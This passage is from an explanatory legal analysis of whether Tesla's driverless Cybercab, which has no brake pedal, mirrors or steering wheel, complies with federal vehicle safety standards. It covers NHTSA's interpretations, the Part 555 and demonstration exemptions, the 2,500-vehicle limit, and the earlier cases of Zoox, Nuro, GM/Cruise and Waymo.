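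The exchange also weakens the argument that the Cybercab has no "turn signal operating unit" for the rules to regulate. S6.6.1 of FMVSS 108 requires the vehicles it covers to have an operating unit and a headlamp beam switch. The standard defines the unit as the part the vehicle's operator uses to work the signals, and NHTSA accepted that the operator could be the software. Tesla therefore has a stronger argument if it says that the Cybercab has an operating unit, run by software, and gives passengers a button that cancels the signal. It is harder to argue that software can work the beam switch, because the rule calls for a movement of the driver's "hand or foot".

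For many other clauses, NHTSA accepted that the wording could fit a car driven by software. It agreed that warning lights could be "visible" to the software and that the rear view could go to the software instead of a person. But it said that it had no test for any of this, and that a manufacturer could not certify a car to a requirement the agency was unable to verify. NHTSA gave this reason for withholding its agreement on most of Google's list.

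NHTSA withdrew that reason four years later, in the 2020 notice. It called the verification condition a mistaken reading of the Safety Act, adopted without substantive discussion and against decades of its own practice. It also said the condition stifled innovation by forcing manufacturers to fit equipment for the convenience of testing. NHTSA rescinded the parts of the Google letter that relied on the condition, but not the reading of "driver" or the finding on the foot control.

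In 2020, NHTSA distinguished between features that a standard requires and features that testers merely use. If FMVSS 135 did not contain the foot-control clause, NHTSA wrote, a manufacturer could certify a car without a brake pedal, even though the road tests call for set forces on one. Because the clause is there, the manufacturer needs an exemption. NHTSA (2019) had already used the same two examples in a notice, listing FMVSS 135 under "Manual Control Required" and FMVSS 126, on stability control, under test procedures that nobody can carry out without manual controls.

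The 2016 letter and the 2020 notice together give Tesla a much better case than either does alone, because the letter treats the self-driving system as the driver and the notice removes the need for an official test. The table shows the result for the main provisions. Its last column gives the current position, which NHTSA has stated only for the foot control and stability control. The other entries in that column are inferences from its reasoning.

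| Provision | NHTSA's answer to Google in 2016 | Position after the 2020 notice |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 135: foot control for the brakes | Software is the driver, but the car does not comply as written | Unchanged: the manufacturer needs an exemption |
| FMVSS 126: stability control | Google cannot certify the car, because the test measures steering-wheel angle | Reversed: other evidence of performance can be enough |
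| FMVSS 108: cancelling turn signals | Automatic cancelling is acceptable, but the car also needs a manual control | Probably unchanged |
| FMVSS 108: headlamp beam switch | The words "hand or foot" rule out software alone | Probably unchanged |
| FMVSS 101: controls and warning lights | Software may operate and "see" them, but NHTSA cannot check | Tesla can probably certify with good evidence |
| FMVSS 135 and 138: brake and tire-pressure warnings | Software may receive them, but NHTSA cannot check | Tesla can probably certify with good evidence |
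| FMVSS 114: braking before the car leaves park | "Depressed" need not mean by a foot, but NHTSA needs more information | Tesla can probably certify with good evidence |
| FMVSS 111: mirrors and rearview image | Software may receive the view, but NHTSA has no criteria for judging it | Open to dispute |

The mirror requirement is the most open to dispute. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that the words "foot control" settled the matter for that requirement, but it did not say the same about "mirror". It agreed that the information a mirror provides could go to the software. Tesla can argue that NHTSA thereby accepted that cameras may replace mirrors, and that the only obstacle was the lack of a test, which no longer matters.

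NHTSA has two answers. In 2016 it said that it lacked performance criteria as well as a test, meaning that it had not decided how much the software must be able to see, and the 2020 notice did nothing to fill that gap. Under the standard, each passenger car must also have an inside mirror, which looks like the kind of required feature that the agency said in 2020 a manufacturer could not leave out.

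Treating software as the driver can also make compliance harder. FMVSS 104, on wipers, draws a reference line through the centre of the driver's seat. Since software has no seat, NHTSA told Google that the company could not certify its car to that provision as written. The rearview-image test raised the same problem, because it depends on the position of the driver's eyes. Google had hoped to avoid such results by treating the person in the left front seat as the driver for some clauses and the software as the driver for others. NHTSA refused, but it let Google use the left side of the car wherever a standard required only a location, such as the tire placard's position.

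Tesla also cannot treat the letter as permission for the Cybercab, because NHTSA confined it to the facts that Google had described and reserved the right to change it. Treating a computer as the driver is hard to reconcile with the regulatory definition of a driver, which NHTSA left unchanged in 2022. If NHTSA now abandoned that interpretation, however, Tesla could object that it had relied on the agency's published view.

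Tesla could make a related objection, that it lacked fair notice. In the 2020 notice, NHTSA acknowledged that a company is entitled to know in advance what a standard requires. It cited *United States v. Chrysler*, a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce a recall because NHTSA had not made clear how it would run a seat-belt anchorage test. Tesla might say that the standards do not make clear what "visible to the driver" requires when the driver is a computer. The objection has some force for clauses like that one, but almost none for the brake pedal, because NHTSA had used a car without one as its published example of a vehicle that a manufacturer may not certify.

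### Controls that Tesla attached and then removed

Tesla's third possible argument is that the Cybercab met the standards with a steering wheel and pedals fitted, and that the law does not require them to stay in place. Some evidence suggests that Tesla may have considered this. In the 2022 rulemaking, it asked NHTSA to allow for removable controls. Teslarati reported that earlier Cybercabs at the factory's crash-test area had temporary wheels and pedals "to meet current federal regulations", though that explanation is the site's own.

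The clearest sign that NHTSA expects this argument is its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), a demand for sworn answers issued a week after the launch. The agency asked whether a person can drive the cars with temporary controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls for its certification, and how removing them would be lawful. It worded the last two questions to cover the possibility that Tesla had relied on temporary controls, so they do not establish that it did.

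The strength of the argument depends on what the temporary controls were for. Tesla might have used them only as test equipment. To check stability control, for instance, engineers could fit a steering wheel to a Cybercab, attach the standard steering machine, run the official test and remove the wheel. FMVSS 126 limits how far the car may keep rotating after the manoeuvre, and the wheel is only there to produce the manoeuvre. In the 2020 notice, NHTSA expressly allowed manufacturers to rely on tests that use "alternative ways of controlling the vehicle". Tesla would need to show that the car behaves the same way when the software steers it, but the method seems legitimate.

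Tesla could use a temporary brake pedal in the same way to measure stopping distances, and the results could support its certification that the car meets the performance limits in FMVSS 135. But they would not satisfy the separate requirement that the car have a foot control. To meet that requirement, Tesla would have to say that the temporary pedal was the required control.

The clause does not state that the foot control must be permanent. The drafters did specify permanence elsewhere, in FMVSS 110, which requires a tire-information placard to be "permanently affixed" to the door pillar. Tesla can therefore argue that a removable pedal is still a pedal, and that a car designed to take one has the control the standard requires.

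However, the pedal is not in the car when it carries passengers. The Safety Act bans introducing a vehicle into commerce unless it complies, so the relevant Cybercab is the one that picks people up in Austin. That car has no foot control for its brakes. If a pedal in Tesla's workshop were enough, a manufacturer could also fit mirrors or air bags for certification and then remove them.

The Safety Act also deals directly with removal. Section 30122(b), known as the make-inoperative ban, prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making inoperative any part of a device or design element installed in a vehicle to comply with an applicable safety standard. The ban keeps a car's safety equipment working after certification. For example, a repair shop may not disconnect an air bag, even if the customer asks.

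The ban does not apply to an ordinary owner who removes equipment from their own car, because owners are not on the list. Tesla owns the Cybercabs in its taxi service, but the ban still applies to it as their manufacturer. There is an exception for a company that reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle while the device is out of action, except for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair. A taxi in paid service does not qualify. NHTSA can also grant exemptions by regulation, as it has for businesses that adapt cars for people with disabilities.

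If Tesla relied on a temporary pedal to meet the foot-control rule, the pedal was a device installed to comply with a standard, and removing it would appear to be what section 30122(b) forbids. If Tesla instead says that the pedal was never there for compliance, and that removing it therefore broke no rule, it gives up its reason for saying that the car met the foot-control requirement.

Tesla might answer that it made nothing inoperative, since the brakes still work and the software applies them. That would be reasonable if FMVSS 135 required only brakes, but it also requires the foot control that operates them, and the ban covers "any part" of a required device.

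The ban might not matter if the cars in service never had controls, because Tesla would have had nothing to remove. Tegtmeyer's April count is consistent with that, though it does not rule out that Tesla fitted steering wheels earlier on the production line and then took them off. If the cars never had controls, Tesla would have to base their certification on controls fitted to another Cybercab. That is acceptable for a performance test on an otherwise identical car, but not for a part that every car must have.

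Relying on the temporary pedal would also undercut Tesla's first argument, because fitting a pedal to satisfy FMVSS 135 treats the foot-control clause as applicable. Tesla could offer the two arguments as alternatives, but it needed a reasonable basis for the certificate at the time of issue. NHTSA asked Tesla to state, for each requirement it considers inapplicable, whether the certification depends on that claim or on something else.

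## What is an exemption, and why would Tesla avoid one?

Tesla would not need these arguments if NHTSA had exempted the Cybercab from the requirements the car does not meet. The Safety Act lets the agency grant exemptions for a limited time and a limited number of vehicles. Such an exemption is usually called a Part 555 exemption, after the part of the federal regulations that sets out the procedure. NHTSA also grants demonstration exemptions, which are quicker, for research and public trials, but they do not suit a taxi service that charges fares.

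### The four grounds

Section 30113 of the Safety Act, titled *General exemptions* in the U.S. Code, allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles from a named standard if the application meets at least one of four grounds and the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Act. *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what an applicant must show on each ground.

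One ground is economic hardship. The manufacturer must have tried in good faith to comply, and compliance must threaten it with "substantial economic hardship". It has to list every part it would need to change, estimate the cost of each change and the effect on the car's price, and submit three years of balance sheets and income statements. It must also explain which other ways of complying it considered and why it rejected them. A company is eligible only if it built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in its most recent year of production. Tesla is far too large to qualify. Its Model Y was the world's best-selling vehicle in 2025, according to 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态*, a Chinese report on the company's December shareholder meeting.

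The other grounds are open to a manufacturer of any size. One is that an exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature. The company must document why the feature is innovative and show that it is at least as safe as the standard it departs from. Tesla could present braking by software as the feature and compare it with braking by pedal. A good overall crash record would not settle that comparison, because the test concerns the feature, not the whole car.

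A company may also apply for an exemption to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, one that emits significantly less of some pollutant than the federal limit allows. The Cybercab is electric and should qualify easily. The safety requirement is also lenient, since it rules out only exemptions that would "unreasonably lower" the vehicle's safety. But "development or field evaluation" fits a trial better than a car that Tesla intends to mass-produce.

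The remaining ground, equal overall safety, fits the Cybercab best, and NHTSA relied on it when it exempted Zoox's robotaxi in July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The applicant must show that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. The applicant describes how the vehicle departs from the standard, lists any safety features that the standards do not require, and supplies any test results for either. This ground allows trade-offs, so Tesla could argue that better crash avoidance makes up for a missing mirror. It would need good evidence of how safely its software drives to support that argument.

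### From application to grant

NHTSA publishes a notice of each application in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comment. It holds no formal hearing, but anyone interested may ask to discuss the application with an official. The agency then publishes its decision and the reasons for it. If NHTSA rejects an application, the company may apply again with new information or arguments.

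NHTSA must also find that an exemption is in the public interest. The agency's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* allows applicants to cite benefits such as safety, innovation, accessibility and environmental protection. Because the statute says that the agency "may" grant an exemption, a company that meets one of the grounds is still not entitled to an exemption.

For automated vehicles, the guidance suggests that applicants provide much more information than the regulation requires. This includes the distance the system has driven, any incidents that caused death or injury, the limits of the sensors' coverage, the shortest distance in which the software can stop the car from its top speed, and the number of vehicles per remote assistant. The guidance is not binding, but an applicant that leaves this information out can expect further questions. NHTSA puts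 applications in a public docket, with any material the company claims is confidential blacked out.

The agency may attach any terms it considers appropriate to an exemption. In the past it rarely did so, and when it did, the terms were fixed for the life of the vehicles. It now intends to use "operational authorizations". The exemption contains a permanent condition that the vehicles operate under NHTSA's continuing oversight, and the authorization sets the current terms, such as where the vehicles may run. A manufacturer that wants to expand to new places or add capabilities can ask for a modified authorization without applying for a new exemption.

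An exemption granted for hardship lasts up to three years, and one granted on any other ground lasts up to two. The manufacturer may build exempt vehicles only during that period. Cars built by then can stay on the road afterwards, but they remain subject to the exemption's terms for life and must carry a label naming the standards they do not meet. If the manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it may keep building until NHTSA decides. The agency can also end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

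### The 2,500-vehicle limit

If NHTSA grants an exemption for any reason other than hardship, the manufacturer can sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles in the US in any 12-month period. A two-year exemption therefore covers at most 5,000 vehicles.

NHTSA's limit on vehicles "sold" also counts those that a manufacturer operates commercially, such as by carrying paying passengers. Tesla could argue that the limit does not cover taxis it keeps and operates itself, and a court might find NHTSA's reading too broad. But the exemption ground of equal overall safety also depends on "selling", which NHTSA interprets just as broadly. If Tesla insisted on the narrow meaning to escape the limit, it would have trouble using that ground for a taxi it never meant to sell.

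The question will matter less once Tesla sells the car. In October, the company said Cybercabs might reach customers by the end of the year (Dow, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, 2026). It opened invitation-only orders at $29,990 in November. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Elon Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" that month and many more in 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

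Musk also gave a long-term production target of one Cybercab every 10 seconds, and perhaps eventually one every five. He set no date for either. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so a factory that ran without stopping at the slower of those rates would build

31,536,000 ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 cars a year.

At 2,500 cars a year, Tesla would need about 1,261 years to build that many under an exemption. No factory runs nonstop, so the table also shows a plant running 16 hours a day, 250 days a year.

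| Quantity | Number of Cybercabs | Years of exempt production |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's estimate of the cars under investigation | about 1,000 | 0.4 |
| One year at one car every 10 seconds, 16 hours a day, 250 days | 1,440,000 | 576 |
| One year at one car every 10 seconds, without stopping | 3,153,600 | about 1,261 |
| One year at one car every 5 seconds, without stopping | 6,307,200 | about 2,523 |

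At one car every 10 seconds, Tesla would use up a year's allowance in just under seven hours. The target may prove unrealistic, but even 100,000 cars a year, a modest figure for a mass-market model, would be 40 times the limit.

The limit would also keep revenue small. At the November price, 2,500 Cybercabs would bring in about $75 million a year. Musk told shareholders that the Cybercab could eventually provide about 15% of Tesla's revenue. According to 肖, he also said that the same investment produces about five times as many Cybercabs as Cybertrucks (Tesla's pickup) and about ten times the profit. Tesla could not achieve those gains by making only a few thousand cars a year.

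However, the limit would hardly matter for Tesla's current fleet. NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 cars is 40% of the 2,500 allowed in one year. Tesla said in December that it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, which suggests that the fleet is still well below the limit.

### The demonstration exemption

Section 30114(a) of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA lift the ban on noncompliant vehicles for purposes such as research, demonstrations, training and racing. The section does not limit the number of vehicles or require public comment. NHTSA typically reviews the application, asks follow-up questions and gives its decision in a letter. It handles these exemptions for self-driving vehicles through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program.

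Until 2025, only imported vehicles could receive this exemption, because NHTSA had written its regulations (49 CFR Part 591) for imports. From 2016 through 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), so most of the projects were probably very small trials.

The restriction gave companies that built their vehicles abroad more ways to test them on American roads than companies that built theirs in the US. On 24 April 2025 NHTSA announced that it would consider US-built vehicles too. It relied directly on the statute, which does not mention where a vehicle comes from, and began work on permanent rules. When the agency issued the first such exemption in August, its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, promised innovators a "speedy review", according to NHTSA.

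The August letter, NHTSA (2025), shows how restrictive such an exemption can be. The letter let Zoox carry members of the public for a year, subject to 28 conditions, one of which barred fares that generate revenue. Zoox could not sell the vehicles or transfer them without permission. It could run them only on listed roads, and not in heavy rain or in winds above 25 mph. It could operate no more than 50 at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency. It had to report any crash within one business day. At the end of the exemption, it had to export the vehicles, destroy them or certify that it would keep them off public roads.

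Tesla could have asked for a demonstration exemption to give free rides in the Cybercab, but not to run the service it launched in September. It didn't need an exemption to test the car, because the Safety Act already has an exception for testing. The letter also required Zoox to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met all applicable standards. Under a similar condition, Tesla would have had to cover the certification it now relies on.

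### Faster decisions

In June 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that critics had been right to fault the Part 555 process "for taking years" (Ashraf, 2025, *NHTSA To Streamline Process For Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Approval*). NHTSA announced a faster process the same month. The agency wrote that it had designed the existing process for traditional vehicles, according to Zafar's *Tesla Shares Rise By 4% After NHTSA Letter*, which suggested that Tesla might now get approval within months. Simshauser said that exemptions would play an "integral role" while the agency updated its standards, WardsAuto reported.

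NHTSA traced the delays to two causes. First, it had been trying to write fixed terms for vehicles whose software would keep changing. Operational authorizations address this by letting the agency assess what a vehicle does now and revise the terms later. Second, the agency had needed long exchanges with applicants to get the information it wanted, which the detailed application instructions address. NHTSA began using the new approach to terms immediately, and in July 2026 it asked for public comment on the instructions.

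Zoox's application shows how long the new process can take. The company applied on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk, and the exemption took effect 343 days later, on 31 July 2026. NHTSA took 201 of those days to open the application for comment, on 11 March. Its notice gave the public until 10 April to respond, and the agency took another 112 days to decide. The demonstration exemption of August 2025 took 60 days from request to grant.

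Eleven months is shorter than several years, but it is still a long wait for a company that is already producing cars. At the same pace, Tesla would have had to apply by about 25 September 2025 to have a decision by the day it launched the taxi service. That estimate is weak because it rests on one case, and the published instructions may help later applicants move faster.

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also changed which vehicles an exemption can cover. Previously, an exemption could cover only vehicles built on or after the date it took effect. According to NHTSA, an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency takes comments, removed that restriction and left the choice of vehicles to the agency's administrator. NHTSA later gave the public 30 more days to comment at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group.

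### Tesla's choice

An exemption would have suited the present taxi service fairly well. It would have settled the dispute over the pedal and any other requirement it covered, and the fleet would have been within the limit. But Tesla would have had to wait for a decision, publish much of its safety case and probably accept federal control over where the cars run. Tesla expects to start service in Miami on 10 December and has named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next markets. With a self-certified car, it doesn't need NHTSA's authorization to enter them, though state rules may still apply.

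The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is a stronger reason for Tesla to avoid an exemption. According to Axios, Musk's strategy depends on building millions of Cybercabs. No Part 555 exemption could allow that unless Congress raised the limit, as pending bills propose. Self-certification has no such limit, so if Tesla's reading of the rules is right, the company also gains a large advantage over a competitor with an exemption.

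But if that reading is wrong, every Cybercab Tesla builds adds to the violation. The mistake would be manageable if it affected 1,000 taxis that Tesla owns and can take off the road itself, but could be very expensive if it affected hundreds of thousands of cars, many of them privately owned.

Tesla may expect NHTSA to change the rules before it reaches that scale. Axios described the company as betting that its interpretation will survive or that Washington will act first. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a July 2026 NHTSA announcement, gives some support to the second possibility. It says that exemptions for individual vehicles may be unnecessary once the agency has updated its standards. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has told investors that the company has "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, though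 that did not prevent the investigation.

New standards would not automatically solve the problem for Cybercabs already on the road, because under the Safety Act a car must meet the standards in force when it was built. The July interim rule may therefore help Tesla, which could now ask for an exemption that covers its existing cars. About 1,000 of them would fit within the limit.

Applying for an exemption would be awkward for Tesla, which has certified on the Cybercab's door-pillar label that the car meets federal safety standards. Tesla would have to explain in the application how the car departs from them. The company could say it was applying only as a precaution, but NHTSA could still use the details to challenge the original certification. It is also unclear whether an exemption granted now would excuse the paid rides Tesla has already sold.

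## How did earlier makers of cars without driver controls get onto the road?

Zoox certified a robotaxi without a brake pedal before Tesla did, in June 2022. Three years later, it stopped relying on that certificate and accepted an exemption. Nuro, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, began by asking for an exemption and received one in 2020. General Motors also asked for one, but gave up after years without an answer.

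### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro's R2 carries groceries and has no room for people. NHTSA described it as an electric low-speed vehicle without manual driving controls. Low-speed vehicles can go no faster than 25 mph, and the federal rules for them are much less strict than those for cars. Their main standard, FMVSS 500, requires mirrors, a windshield and a parking brake, among other things, but no brake pedal.

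Nuro asked for a two-year exemption from three provisions of that standard, covering mirrors, windshield glass and the rearview image. It petitioned in October 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuro Self-Driving Car Scores First Federal Regulator Approval*, and NHTSA announced its approval about 16 months later, on 6 February 2020. According to NHTSA (2020), then Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao said mirrors and windshields "no longer make sense" on such a vehicle.

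NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* rests on two of the four statutory grounds: field-testing a low-emission vehicle, and equal overall safety. On rear visibility, NHTSA excused Nuro only from the limit on how long the image may stay on the screen after the vehicle stops reversing. Nuro's vehicle, the R2, still had to meet the other image requirements, so NHTSA evidently thought a vehicle with nobody aboard could meet them. That helps Tesla a little on the rearview image, but not on mirrors, for which Nuro needed an exemption.

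According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Grants Low-Speed Driverless Delivery Vehicle Safety Exemption* (2020), the exemption allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, which is the statutory maximum. The exemption also required Nuro to report to NHTSA on how the vehicles and their software performed, and to inform the communities where it used them.

Nuro's case is of little use for understanding the Cybercab's main problem, because Nuro never had to deal with the foot-control rule and its vehicle carried no passengers. The same will be true of Robomart's case. Robomart also has a driverless low-speed vehicle, and NHTSA was reviewing its application in July 2026.

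### General Motors, Cruise and Waymo

General Motors (GM) petitioned twice. NHTSA opened the first petition, for a driverless car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, to public comment in March 2019, on the same day as Nuro's. Bloomberg Government reported that NHTSA had still not decided on GM's petition when it approved the R2. GM later withdrew the petition.

In February 2022 GM and Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, petitioned again for an exemption, this time for the Origin, a boxy shuttle with facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. They never received it, as InsideEVs noted. In July 2024 GM dropped the Origin in favour of a new version of the Bolt. It told shareholders that the Origin's unusual design had created regulatory uncertainty and that the Bolt would cost much less per vehicle. GM withdrew the petition later that year.

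California had also suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Other companies besides GM were kept waiting too. NHTSA spent years reviewing several such petitions without acting on them, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Waymo avoided the problem by converting ordinary cars and leaving their manual controls in place. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in January 2025 that a new Waymo vehicle would also have human controls because the law required them in cars certified to the federal standards.

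Waymo's taxi service does not operate under the same exemption as Zoox's, because a driverless car that keeps the required controls needs no permission from NHTSA. Zoox's exemption of July 2026 was the agency's first under Part 555 for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

### Zoox certifies its own robotaxi

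Zoox's robotaxi is an electric vehicle with two facing rows of seats. It can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox certified it on 30 June 2022.

Zoox already knew that NHTSA disagreed with its reading of the brake standard, and had filed a public comment objecting a month after the 2020 notice. In spring 2022 it told NHTSA that it would certify the vehicle anyway, and invited officials to see it.

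NHTSA replied on 6 September with its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, which contained 20 requests. The agency asked whether the vehicle had a driver, and whether Zoox thought any requirement did not apply because the vehicle lacked a human driver or manual controls. It also asked how a vehicle with no foot control could meet the foot-control clause. Another request quoted a social media post in which Zoox, which had certified its robotaxi as a passenger car, had said that the robotaxi did not need wipers to see in the rain because it "isn't a car".

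Zoox (2022) answered under oath on 7 November. Most of the detailed answers are hidden in the public copy, but its opening pages contain a legal argument, something Tesla has not published.

The Safety Act defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for *performance*, and Zoox inferred from this that the standards should set results and not dictate designs. Where a clause could be read as demanding a particular part, Zoox used the clause's safety purpose, its origins and NHTSA's reasons for adopting it to work out what it required of a driverless vehicle. Zoox relied on the 2020 notice for the right to certify a car that the official procedures cannot test.

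It then pointed to occasions when NHTSA had read a rule flexibly. The best example is from 1999. FMVSS 102 required that the engine starter not work while the car was in gear. Read literally, this banned hybrid cars that switch the engine off at a red light and restart it in drive. NHTSA planned to amend the rule and said that, until then, it would read the clause as applying only to a *driver's* use of the starter, so the car could restart its own engine.

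That letter shows that NHTSA has sometimes put a rule's purpose ahead of its literal wording, and Tesla could cite it too. But NHTSA was narrowing a prohibition so that it did not cover a harmless case, whereas Zoox wanted to leave out a part that the text requires. Zoox's reading also went against the agency's published view, while the flexible reading in 1999 was the agency's own.

Zoox's testing was more conventional than its legal theory. The company said it had assessed 20 standards with NHTSA's own procedures, four with minor changes and three with new methods for applying the controls. It also hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses. Zoox could therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care over the vehicle's performance, even if it was wrong about which parts were required.

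### The investigation and the way out

NHTSA was not satisfied and opened an audit query on 3 March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), it wanted to know how far Zoox's certification depended on "unilaterally developed test procedures" and on decisions that certain standards did not apply. The audit covered one vehicle.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In December the agency sent Zoox a report listing eight standards that the vehicles appeared not to meet. The vehicles had no brake pedals, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers.

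The inspectors also found that the windshields were not made of the required glass. This was a different sort of failing, since glass can injure a passenger in a crash whether or not anyone is driving. Michael Brooks, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, said it raised the question of what other problems only crash tests would reveal. The finding matters for Tesla because an audit of missing driver controls can also uncover unrelated faults.

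Zoox stood by its certificate when the report became public in March 2025. At the time, it was running a small pilot fleet in California and Nevada and had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests. California requires autonomous vehicles to meet the federal standards, so the findings also put Zoox's state permission in doubt. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, said he did not know how the state could let the tests continue without an exemption from NHTSA. The state's motor vehicle department noted that the federal review was ongoing and did not stop the tests.

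The dispute ended without either side changing its legal position. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), dated 5 June, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It suggested that NHTSA could resolve the dispute by issuing an interpretation, but acknowledged the agency's view that an exemption was required. Zoox therefore asked for a demonstration exemption, on the understanding that its robotaxis could keep running while NHTSA considered the request.

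NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the audit the same day. By then the audit covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption applied to all except some from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had already taken off public roads. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when an exemption was available. The document mentions neither a recall nor a penalty.

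Zoox had to remove or cover its old compliance statements, post notices inside and outside the vehicles that they were exempt, and tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded. In California, an earlier request to the state's utilities commission had relied on the federal certification, so Zoox (2025) filed a new request, which asked the commission to excuse it from inspecting equipment that the robotaxi does not have.

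The demonstration exemption put Zoox's vehicles under much closer supervision than certified cars. NHTSA required Zoox to have a trained employee on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. Zoox also had to report each time a vehicle was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and to keep video of software disengagements and other listed events for at least four months.

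NHTSA chose to make the ban on fare revenue a condition, and in theory, it might not impose the same condition on another company. Zoox had not asked to keep any fares, but it argued in a footnote that section 30114 does not forbid commercial activity. It cited a proposed rule from January 2025 in which NHTSA said it could allow some.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after the audit closed. This time it listed the requirements its vehicle did not meet. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), published on 11 March, cites the missing brake pedal as an example. Zoox had answered questions from NHTSA in January and supplied more documents, including its training material for first responders.

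The notice drew 120 comments. TTD, a federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to refuse Zoox's petition, arguing that the company had not shown its vehicle to be as safe as a compliant one. If NHTSA approved it, TTD wanted the agency to demand data on every significant malfunction and every remote intervention by staff.

NHTSA approved the petition in late July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The table lists the likely conflict with each standard, based on the inspection, the Special Order and NHTSA's plans to amend the rules, and compares the Cybercab's position.

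| Standard | Likely conflict in Zoox's vehicle | Does the Cybercab share it? |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 135: brakes | No foot control | Yes |
| FMVSS 111: rear visibility | No mirrors | Yes |
| FMVSS 108: lights and signals | No steering wheel or manual control to cancel the turn signals | Probably, at least in part |
| FMVSS 103: defrosting | No defogger | Only if Tesla left it out |
| FMVSS 104: wipers | No wipers | Only if Tesla left them out |
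| FMVSS 205: glass | Wrong type of windshield glass | Only if Tesla made the same choice |
| FMVSS 201: interior impact | Sun visors | Only if Tesla left them out |
| FMVSS 208: crash protection | Warning labels | Only if Tesla left them out |

NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption on the ground that its vehicle was as safe overall as a compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2026) that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent performance requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving software would "operate appropriately".

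Morrison was distinguishing the vehicle, whose braking an engineer can measure, from the software that drives it. No federal standard yet sets how well software must drive, so NHTSA used the conditions to deal with that uncertainty. The conditions partly answer TTD's objection because the agency can act on the data, but they do not prove in advance that the software drives safely.

The conditions resemble those of the demonstration exemption, with some changes. Zoox may now charge fares, subject to state and local approval. It may also carry accompanied children under eight, whom the earlier exemption excluded. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times and work in the United States. Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles run, and it may not sell the vehicles to the public.

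It must also keep the vehicles off the road in bad weather, tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. Baker Donelson highlights a "kill switch" requirement that lets the agency order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent risk. NHTSA has said it will use the reports to help write national standards for automated driving.

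### Zoox and Tesla compared

Zoox first declared itself compliant, as Tesla has, and spent three years defending the claim. By 2026 it had asked for permission instead, and *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it* (Stan, 2026) contrasts that request with Tesla's declaration. Tesla is now about where Zoox was in 2022 and 2023, but with a much larger fleet and already charging fares.

| | Zoox | Tesla |
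|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Two facing rows of seats, drives in either direction, top speed 75 mph | Two-seat coupe with forward-facing seats |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras, no lidar |
| Legal claim | Certified in June 2022, then accepted exemptions while defending the certificate | Certified to all applicable standards, with its reasons confidential |
| Start of the audit | Eight months after certification | The day paid service began |
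| Vehicles under audit | 1 at the start, 64 at the end | About 1,000 |
| Paid rides | Only after the July 2026 exemption | From the launch |
| Limit on numbers | 2,500 a year | None, if the certificate is valid |
| Sales to the public | Forbidden | Planned |

The Cybercab's design probably leaves Tesla with fewer problems than Zoox had. Officials had to ask Zoox which end of its vehicle was the front, because many requirements depend on the answer. The Cybercab has a clear front and an ordinary seating layout, which fits the crash rules that NHTSA revised in 2022. Tesla can also avoid several of Zoox's conflicts with the rules by fitting wipers or a sun visor, but the missing brake pedal would still be a problem.

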